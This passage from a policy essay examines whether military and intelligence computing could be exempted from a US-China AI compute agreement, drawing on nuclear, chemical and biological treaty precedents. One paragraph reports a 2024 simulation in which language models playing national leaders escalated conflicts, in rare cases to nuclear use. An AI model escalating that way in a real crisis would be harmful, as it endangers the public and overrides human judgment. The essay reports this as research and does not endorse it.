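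In their account, the trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or hard to tell from a legitimate one, because catching it takes more intrusion. It is also worse when the site holds unrelated secrets. A classified data centre has both problems, at least under a low cap. A large commercial one is easier to deal with. Daley places large-scale AI computing somewhere between missile silos, which are fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

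The historical cases fit this logic fairly well. In the 1920s and 1930s, Britain, the United States and other powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. They never agreed limits on aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

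Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had been told to conceal the weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam's life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and they could misread a defence agency's refusal to admit chip inspectors in the same way.

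Coe and Vaynman chose their cases and judged how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials said at the time, which makes it hard to separate real danger from a convenient excuse. In their own account of the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles (the INF Treaty), the Soviet leadership came to believe that its generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and it overruled them. An intelligence agency may likewise have embarrassing reasons to keep inspectors out, such as expensive chips sitting idle. Political leaders would have to ask which secrets an inspection would actually expose.

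### When better monitoring helps the spy

An AI that can detect a forbidden training run in a set of logs can also work out from the same logs what else the site has been doing. Daley therefore only partly accepts the argument that better sensors and analysis would solve this problem by letting a verifier learn more about compliance with less access.

Daley's test case is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size. One state hands over less data because it fears what the other's AI might infer, which leaves the other less sure that the first is complying. Better analysis recovers some of the lost certainty, but it also makes the extra inferences harder to limit, so the first state assumes the worst and withholds more, and the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubt and demand more access.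 Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

The nuclear test ban talks offer a precedent for deciding how much monitoring is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not results derived from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

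Better monitoring has also made agreements possible. American and Soviet talks on freezing their missile forces failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the spy satellites that arrived in between, which let each side check the other's forces without entering its bases. Daley's loop, by contrast, applies to information that the host hands over. AI may help or harm an agreement depending on whether it improves faster at finding hidden data centres from outside or at extracting secrets from the reports that declared data centres file. It will probably do both, and Daley does not measure which effect is larger.

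Daley proposes a remedy the essay calls filterability. The equipment and institutions should separate the answer about compliance from any other information, instead of leaving inspectors to promise to ignore it. The inspected state should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Before a regime started, technicians would test how much its reports would reveal to a rival that asked many questions and combined the answers with other sources.

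The INF Treaty used a simple form of this idea. American negotiators gave up their demand for inspections anywhere at any time, partly because they realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Instead they proposed watching a single factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles.

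A sensor at the gate can measure a missile's size and shape. A forbidden training run may differ from permitted work only in its purpose and how much computation it uses, and the agency wants to hide the purpose. Daley calls it conjecture that filterability could work for large-scale computing against a hostile state. Recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but this falls far short of a working monitoring regime. Filtering the agreed reports also could not stop a rival's intelligence service from learning the same things from other sources.

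### What the exchange of nuclear bases proves

One reply to the secrecy objection is that rivals have disclosed more sensitive locations. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Nearly all states have also disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are. Disclosing the address of a server hall seems a small request by comparison.

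The reply is persuasive for addresses. Satellites had already photographed the silos, and they can photograph a large data centre. The arms treaties also let each side keep its most important secret, the location of its missile submarines on patrol, so neither side's list made a disarming first strike possible. A state could likewise keep copies of its models and spare capacity at several sites, so that a rival with the list could not destroy everything at once. The smallest classified sites are the exception, because declaring them might reveal to outsiders that they exist.

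The comparison with missile treaties fails because a training cap requires some evidence of what the chips are doing. Inspectors under those treaties counted and located weapons but did not ask where they were aimed. Asking an intelligence agency for evidence of its chips' activity is close to asking for its target list. A rule that limited only the number of chips at a classified site would be much closer to the nuclear precedent.

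Baker argues that secrecy and security concerns would shrink to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control only if engineers first developed private, secure and affordable ways to inspect chips. Baker adds that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, because AI security currently ranks lower among their priorities.

Even exchanges of information about nuclear weapons depended on politics. Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. An agency that had declared its data centres could similarly stop filing reports, but the other parties to the agreement would still have the addresses.

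## How laws and draft agreements treat military computing

The main international laws on AI, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, avoid the conflict over secrecy by leaving defence out. Neither law provides for monitoring chips, but a negotiator who wanted to exempt defence from a chip agreement would probably start from their wording. Researchers who draft chip agreements tend instead to apply one set of rules to every large group of chips, whoever owns it. A few other texts would give military AI its own rules.

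### What the European laws leave out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places safety and transparency duties on organisations that sell or use AI in Europe. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that they sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

The Act's preamble gives three reasons. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security is each member state's sole responsibility. The drafters also thought that international law was a better framework than EU rules for AI in the use of lethal force, and that intelligence services had their own operational needs and national rules. The first reason concerns how European countries share power with the EU, so it would not apply to an agreement between the United States and China. The other two might apply, though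 international law has no rules about how much computation an army may use.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A company that sells one image-recognition system to both an army and a hospital has to meet the Act's requirements. If the army takes a system built for hospitals and uses it to find tanks, that use is exempt. If the police later use the army's version, they have to make sure it meets the Act's requirements.

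A chip agreement could not easily copy this approach. The same chip can analyse intercepted calls and later train a commercial model, and a verifier that only counts chips would not detect the change. Drafters would more likely have to exempt named buildings or listed chips and find a way to stop a state from using them for anything else.

The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission. This duty applies to developers who put a model on the EU market, so a defence ministry that trained an equally large model for its own use would probably not have to notify the Commission.

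The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, repeating a clause in the organisation's 1949 statute. The exemption for national security is more limited. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's use of AI therefore has to meet those standards, but the convention gives foreign inspectors no right to check.

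In August 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack and other researchers drew a similar boundary in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not individual companies, based on how well they regulate AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. One model for the organisation was the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose founding convention covers airliners but not military, customs or police aircraft.

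Trade pressure suits civilian AI, because a company that cannot export unless its government is certified has a reason to want certification. An army that uses its own model at home has no such reason, because it sells nothing. Other countries could still punish its government with an import ban, but they would first have to discover the violation, and reviewing how a country regulates its companies would reveal little about its army.

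### One rule for every large cluster

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the opposite approach. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think anyone who built it, anywhere, would threaten everyone else, so a secret military project would be as dangerous as a commercial one.

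The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24.

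The 16-chip rule matters most for classified computing. It applies whatever the chips are used for, so it would affect even an agency that only translates phone calls. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, has about 160 times the permitted number of chips. The agreement's outline makes exceptions for safe, narrow uses of AI such as self-driving cars, but none for armed forces.

Monitoring would also be intrusive at first. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which would allow finer control with fewer inspections. Until engineers develop them, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, including those in classified rooms.

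Armed forces could keep using the models they already have, because the agreement aims to preserve the use of existing AI. They could also do small fine-tuning jobs without approval. The PLA's ChatBIT project, for example, probably used less than a hundredth of the computation that would require approval. But a defence ministry could not train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

Military laboratories would also face limits on research. The treaty would restrict work on better training methods, which would let a state build a more capable model without using more computation. Approved training runs could use only approved methods. The verifiers would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. Under current American law, an official who told a foreign inspector about a classified training run would commit a crime, so the United States would have to change its secrecy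 rules or authorise such disclosures.

Under the treaty, intelligence agencies would also work with police forces to search for undeclared chips, using supply-chain records, electricity use and their own sources. The United States and China would each keep the right to run independent checks on the other. An agency such as the NSA would therefore search for hidden Chinese data centres while its own computers were open to inspection. It would probably analyse its findings on those computers, so Chinese inspectors might learn how it searches.

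Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet. They say this could change as governments recognise how superintelligence would affect the balance of power, and give this as a reason to act soon. They concede that governments are not now willing to sign such an agreement, and suggest starting by exchanging information and building up in stages. They don't say in their outline whether classified sites would join at the first stage or the last, and a defence ministry would want to know this before agreeing to either.

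Harack and colleagues' 2025 report is less drastic about what an agreement should limit, but it also includes secret work. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that verification has to cover states' secret uses of AI. Otherwise, a state that wanted to cheat would know exactly where to do it. Including secret work makes verification much harder, which probably contributes to their judgement that states could not verify such rules today. Harack and Trager, who led the report, also led the 2023 proposal for civilian AI.

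The 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) propose placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to enforce agreed rules. They suggest that verifying military AI development may matter more than verifying commercial development. That is plausible if the aim is to prevent war, because a rival's secret weapons programme is more frightening than its commercial AI products. For now, monitoring only commercial developers would still cover most of the training behind American military AI, but that share would probably shrink each year if governments began to train their own large models.

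### Government chips in Plan A

The most detailed recent plan for a US-China agreement is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. They call it Plan A because they recommend it rather than predict it. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them all to licensed data centres that the other side could audit.

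Alexander's summary makes no separate provision for government chips, so under its general rule the spy agencies' chips would go to audited sites along with everyone else's. The plan expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, so it discusses military AI mainly as a form of cheating. In one scenario, China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military model it can. By the plan's calculations, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

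The AI Futures Project told a reader that the hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in one branch of the scenario. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Exempting defence could invalidate the estimate of a decade, because each government would have an unmonitored pool on top of whatever it hid. If a tenth of the government capacity that Amazon plans were classified and exempt, the American pool could hold about 130,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of the hidden Chinese project's total, without the United States hiding anything.

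According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, either state could eventually halt the other's chips using cryptographic software built into them. Until that software was ready, the chips would have cruder off switches or be easy to stop in some other way. Defence ministries would object to this ability as strongly as to chip licences, since a rival could use it in a war.

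Alexander argues that the rules are less burdensome than they sound, and compares them to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and prove that their stock is secure, and most people never notice. The comparison is a fair reply to critics who fear that ordinary computer users would live under surveillance. It does not help much with classified sites, because a pharmacy's inspectors come from its own government.

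In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman asks who would inspect infrastructure linked to the military. Friedman thinks China's government is good at building data centres and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits or truthful disclosure of military activity. Each side would also have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, and trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman therefore rejects supporters' claim that the deal would be "trustless".

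Friedman gives no cases to support the point about China, and closed governments do not always refuse inspectors. The Soviet Union accepted them under the INF Treaty. But those inspections covered a few types of missile, while Plan A would cover nearly all advanced computing.

The plan's timetable is also doubtful. Alexander says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, whereas Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists much of the core inspection and monitoring work as not started or behind schedule. Classified sites would need the most mature equipment, so they would probably come under monitoring last.

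Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and managed access to declared civilian clusters. Managed access lets inspectors in but allows the host to hide sensitive things, as long as it can still show compliance. Friedman's list does not include military clusters, so in practice they would be exempt at first.

### Rules for defence alone

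In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want diplomatic agreements that focus on military AI and limit uses that endanger the public, weaken deterrence or upset the balance of power. They work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but write in a personal capacity.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers had five language models act as national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A simulation is weak evidence of what officers would let a model do in a real crisis. But the models were ordinary commercial products, so a limit on the size of training runs might miss the danger.

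A limit on how armies use models would be harder to check than a limit on computing. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements, such as neutron readings, that experts on both sides accept. No comparable test shows in advance that an AI system will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for binding limits on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative. These measures, which include exchanging information about military research, reduce the risk of misunderstanding without setting limits. A separate channel for such exchanges would be easier to negotiate than inspections, but it would not reveal whether a classified data centre was training a forbidden model.

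Governments already apply separate AI rules to their own secret work. In October 2024 the White House issued a memorandum on AI in national security systems, the computers that American military and intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive work (White House, 2024). It came from an executive order, mainly about civilian AI, that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The memorandum's classified annex covered matters including countering rivals' use of AI. Foreign governments cannot check whether an agency is obeying rules they are not allowed to read, so an international version would need at least a shared text.

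### Who decides what counts as national security

The scope of a national security exemption depends on what counts as national security, and neither European law defines it. The AI Act largely leaves the definition to member states, within limits. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected several governments' claim that their rules on storing phone and internet records fell outside EU law because they protected national security, ruling that this reason alone was not enough. An agreement between the United States and China would have no such court, so each country would probably judge its own claims.

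American law has a more exact test, which counts a computer system as a national security system if its work involves intelligence, military command, weapons or code-breaking, or is critical to a military or intelligence mission. The mission-critical category excludes routine work such as payroll and logistics, which would keep much of GenAI.mil's office work out of an exemption based on this test. But a system also qualifies if its owner has to protect it as classified, so a state that adopted the test could exempt a forbidden training run by moving it to a classified network.

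Fujimoto and Benz instead define military AI systems by their user, as those that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. This definition is easier to apply, but an exemption based on it would cover AI that processes an army's travel forms as well as AI for targeting, and any commercial model the army used. It would also leave out the CIA, which is a civilian agency.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no exemption for military computing, but someone would still have to decide which research is restricted and which uses are safe enough for an exception. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. If an American laboratory said that a secret project was an allowed use and China disagreed, the council could easily deadlock while they were the only members.

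Plan A relies on bargaining to settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the American president telephones Xi Jinping, and they threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that states would not accept a deal that lets each cripple the other's computing without first going through a procedure for settling disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, had chosen to let governments handle disputes case by case, and would welcome a better design.

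The essay's example of a better approach is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which gives its members a formal way to settle disputes. Its rules also contain a security exemption that lets a country take action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the American claim that this exemption covered US tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review a country's judgement of its national security, and kept the tariffs.

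## Defence exclusions in nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have let states keep some military work away from inspectors, in some cases for more than 50 years. Their record shows how governments have used these defence exclusions and how rivals have reacted.

### Military material in the nuclear-weapon states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called safeguards. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use and are meant to show that none of it has gone into a bomb.

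The five nuclear-weapon states never agreed to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and their military material stays outside the system. The preamble to Britain's agreement, published by the UK government (2018), notes that the non-nuclear-weapon states undertook to accept such safeguards. Each of the five has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. Under these voluntary agreements, the host lists the eligible sites and the IAEA chooses among them. The agency usually inspects only a few, because finding that uranium had gone into weapons would mean little in a country that may lawfully make them.

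Outsiders therefore have to estimate the military stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, has put Russia's highly enriched uranium at about 680 tonnes, plus or minus 120 tonnes. At the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms for one bomb, 120 tonnes would be enough for nearly 5,000 bombs.

The exclusion caused more resentment than suspicion, since other countries knew what the five nuclear-weapon states were doing with the material. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their commercial secrets while American competitors went uninspected. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American nuclear sites to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security.

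An agreement on AI chips could not copy the NPT's exemption for the military material of the five nuclear-weapon states. The NPT can exempt that material because it does not limit it. A cap on AI training would bind the United States and China, so exempting their military chips would leave out part of what the agreement was supposed to limit.

### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

States without nuclear weapons can also take nuclear material out of safeguards. The NPT forbids them to make bombs but not to run warships on nuclear power, and some submarine reactors burn weapons-grade uranium. Navies keep the reactor designs secret.

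Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), lets a state remove nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons. The state must tell the agency about the activity, make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended, and show that it has not already promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then agree when safeguards will stop. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

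While the material is outside safeguards, the state has to keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports. The agency's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting, and under the IAEA text it shall not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors would know how much uranium the navy had declared and how enriched it was, but the paragraph would give them no right to look inside the reactor.

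Paragraph 14 sets no upper limit, but a separate exemption in the same document does. It lets a state exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with the uranium counted according to its enrichment. That amount is of little use for making a bomb, since the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one. Diplomats have argued about paragraph 14 for years but have rarely disputed the one-kilogram exemption.

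### AUKUS

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia will acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines carrying conventional weapons. The first, American Virginia-class boats, should arrive in the early 2030s. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, Rauf (2026) puts the fuel's enrichment at 93% to 97.3%, which is weapons-grade. The fuel would come in sealed reactors that never need refuelling.

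Australia has not yet agreed its paragraph 14 arrangement (Article 14 in its safeguards agreement). Talks were still going on in June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026), and had not finished by 10 September, when a British diplomat answered Chinese criticism at the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. Under the AUKUS partners' agreement, in force since January 2025, Britain and the United States cannot transfer nuclear material or equipment to Australia until the arrangement exists, as the mission has told the board.

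Inspectors already check the parts of Australia's nuclear submarine programme that they can reach. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion: Australia* (2024) describes a visit to the naval base that will maintain the submarines, a design check of the planned construction yard, environmental sampling and analysis of satellite images. Australia and the agency were also discussing how much the IAEA could verify before the fuel left safeguards, and when safeguards would resume. Measuring the fuel just before the exclusion begins would at least give inspectors a reliable starting figure.

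China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the board's agenda. It argues that paragraph 14 was never meant to cover weapons-grade uranium supplied by a nuclear-weapon state, and that all IAEA members should have a say in the arrangement. The partners call this a political campaign. They reply in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the NPT permits transfers at any enrichment level for purposes other than nuclear weapons, and that the agency has authority to negotiate confidentially with each state. They also say that the finished arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action", a phrase that doesn't settle whether the board could reject it.

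China is a rival of all three partners and has reason to want the submarines delayed. But Rauf, a former IAEA official who first wrote about submarines and safeguards in 1988, shares part of the concern. He calls paragraph 14 a loophole and expects Australia, Brazil and South Korea to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside the agency's accounting. A thousand kilograms of weapons-grade uranium would be enough for 40 bombs. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, but Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse that promise.

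Australia is unlikely to try to steal fuel from a welded reactor, and it would be hard to do so unnoticed. The precedent is a bigger worry, because Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop nuclear propulsion for ships, and it could ask for whatever terms Australia gets. According to Rauf, the partners at first said they would set the standard for every other country, but after China and others objected, they said their terms would apply only to AUKUS.

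### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil is designing its own submarine and will fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement provides for safeguards not to apply, but Brazil's agreement calls for "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use for propulsion. That wording makes it easier to argue that some checking should continue.

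Brazil opened talks on those procedures in December 2021 and proposed a text in May 2022. The IAEA answered with its own measures. Its *Naval nuclear propulsion: Brazil* (2024) says these were meant to protect sensitive information while showing that no fuel had been diverted. The agency and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate have since been checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor, using a procedure written to hide the reactor's secret features.

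Brazil's talks with the IAEA had sped up, according to the *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2025). In February 2026 Rauf wrote that they had reportedly made more initial progress than Australia's, but that other IAEA members still had no clear picture of the procedures. Brazil has time to finish the talks. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the country's first nuclear-powered submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

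South Korea also has a plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which President Trump backed in late 2025. In its first report on the plan, in November 2026, the IAEA expressed satisfaction with South Korea's conduct so far, as 이 (2026) reported in *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?*. The foreign ministry said it would work out detailed verification measures with the agency. However, South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the IAEA, though the amounts were tiny.

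In more than 50 years, no state has run a submarine under paragraph 14. Canada came closest in the late 1980s, then cancelled its submarines. All the disputes so far have taken place before any fuel moved, so they are not evidence of whether the reporting would work. They do show the value of negotiating first. The AUKUS partners can't deliver the reactors until the IAEA agrees, but American and Chinese agencies already have their AI chips and could keep using them while talks continued.

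### The American exclusion for national security

Baker found that the original safeguards system, which concentrated on the sites that states declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places that handle no nuclear material.

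The United States signed its own version of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol in 1998, and it came into force in 2009. It accepted all the measures in the model but kept the right to refuse them where they would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places or information connected with them. No state without nuclear weapons has a clause like this.

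American officials alone decide what the exclusion covers. They review the country's declarations before sending them to the IAEA in Vienna, which does not learn what they have left out. The IAEA can ask to visit the civilian research centres, factories and mines that the United States declares, but American officials can limit what the visitors see. The Senate, which has to approve treaties, wanted assurances about the exclusion and the security of the sites before the protocol came into force.

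Almost nobody has complained about the clause, although it looks like a perfect loophole. The protocol is meant to find hidden weapons programmes, and the United States openly acknowledges its own. It joined mainly to encourage other countries to accept the protocol, and its exclusion did not make them less secure. China's protocol is much narrower, covering little more than its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, and it has caused no major dispute either.

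American negotiators might propose the same wording for a chip agreement, because the Senate has already accepted it once. Its effect would be very different there, because it would let American officials decide whether the verifier could look for a secret American training run above the cap, which would violate the agreement. China would be unlikely to accept that without demanding the same right.

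### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely but allows work on protection against them. Armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. Its strictest rules apply to the chemicals in Schedule 1, which include sarin, VX and mustard gas.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time for all permitted purposes combined, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. With minor exceptions, it must make them in a single small-scale facility that it has named. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work.

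The state declares these sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and reports every year what each one made and used, along with its plans for the following year. It must give 180 days' notice before opening a new one. OPCW inspectors visit to check that the declared quantities are right and that the total stays under a tonne. They can do this without judging whether a particular gas mask experiment was defensive.

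Ten milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so a tonne contains about 100 million lethal doses. The drafters' one-tonne limit still makes sense because a tonne is ample for a laboratory but far less than an army needs to fight a war. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty.

This means the cap does not prevent small attacks. In 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it and suggested that the poison might have come from Porton Down, the British defence laboratory a few miles away. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was but had no mandate to say who had made it. Annual reports would not have settled the dispute either, because Schedule 1 did not include the Novichoks until member states added them in 2019.

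The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, with no limit on the total quantity. This exception plainly covers tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments then argued for nearly two decades about whether using such drugs counted as law enforcement. In 2021 the convention's members decided by majority vote, with Russia voting against, that spraying them as an aerosol did not.

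### Biological defence without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to make or keep microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It sets no numerical limit on quantities and has no inspectors. A limit in grams would achieve little, since a state could grow a large batch of microbes from a single vial.

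Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention decides for itself what protection requires. Since the late 1980s members have agreed to exchange yearly reports that include their biodefence programmes, but many send none and nobody checks the ones that arrive. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states have vetoes.

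The Biological Weapons Convention did little to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a civilian drug company. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme and defected in 1992, said its scientists assumed the Americans were doing the same. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but the convention gave it no way to prove that.

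American projects came under suspicion later. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same undetected, and had made harmless bacteria in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered and that might defeat the American vaccine.

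The government said that all three were defensive and legal. It argued that nobody could build good detectors or vaccines without knowing what an attacker might use. Critics replied that Washington would have called the same work in Iran or Iraq a violation. The bomblet was the hardest to defend, because the convention separately bans weapons designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes", with no exception for research. Some American officials had doubted that the tests were legal. The bomblet's legality depended on whether a copy built for study has a hostile purpose, which inspectors could not determine by examining the device.

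The United States had not mentioned the projects in its yearly reports. Six weeks earlier it had rejected a draft protocol that would have required states to declare their biodefence work and accept visits, saying that the draft would not catch cheats and would put secrets at risk. Officials told the New York Times that the need to protect projects like these was a significant reason for the rejection. The treaty's members have not agreed on inspections since.

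The anthrax letters that killed five Americans began to arrive a few weeks after the article. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an officially defensive programme had supplied the material for an attack without its managers' knowledge.

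Suspicion of protective work has continued. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. No evidence has supported the charge. Western governments called it disinformation but had no inspection reports to cite in response.

### What caps changed

A defence exclusion seems to cause mistrust when the excluded work could hide what the treaty forbids, whether or not the exclusion is capped. The American exclusion in the Additional Protocol is open-ended but has caused very little mistrust. It could not hide forbidden work, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States make nuclear weapons. Activities excluded under paragraph 14 could hide forbidden work, and rivals complained before any uranium had changed hands. In biology, protective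 work and forbidden work can be the same experiment, and the accusations have lasted for decades.

Where excluded work could hide a violation, a cap lets inspectors check a quantity against a limit, so rivals don't have to agree about a scientist's motives. The best evidence comes from comparing capped and uncapped exclusions within a single agreement, where the members and inspectors are the same. In IAEA safeguards agreements, the one-kilogram exemption has caused less dispute than paragraph 14, the uncapped exclusion for permitted military uses. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the one-tonne allowance that covers nerve agents has been less divisive than the uncapped exception for law enforcement.

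The one-tonne limit would achieve little if OPCW inspectors couldn't visit the facility. The chemical industry's long experience of measuring its products also helped make the limit work. A cap does nothing about undeclared sites. After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, OPCW staff spent years finding gaps in its declaration.

### Where chips differ

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names both the nuclear and the chemical regimes as models for restricting AI training. Chips, like uranium and unlike germs, can be counted and cannot be grown from a sample, and they come from a few factories. An agency could report the number and type of its chips, much as a navy would report the quantity and composition of its fuel under paragraph 14.

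But the nuclear and chemical limits are limits on a stock of material, and chips are not used up. A laboratory that tests gas masks with a kilogram of sarin has to make more. A thousand H100s can do as much computing next year as they did this year. To turn a training cap into a chip cap, negotiators would have to say how long the exempt chips might spend on one run:

| Training cap | Largest pool that needs at least a year to reach it | Largest pool that needs at least five years |
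|---|---|---|
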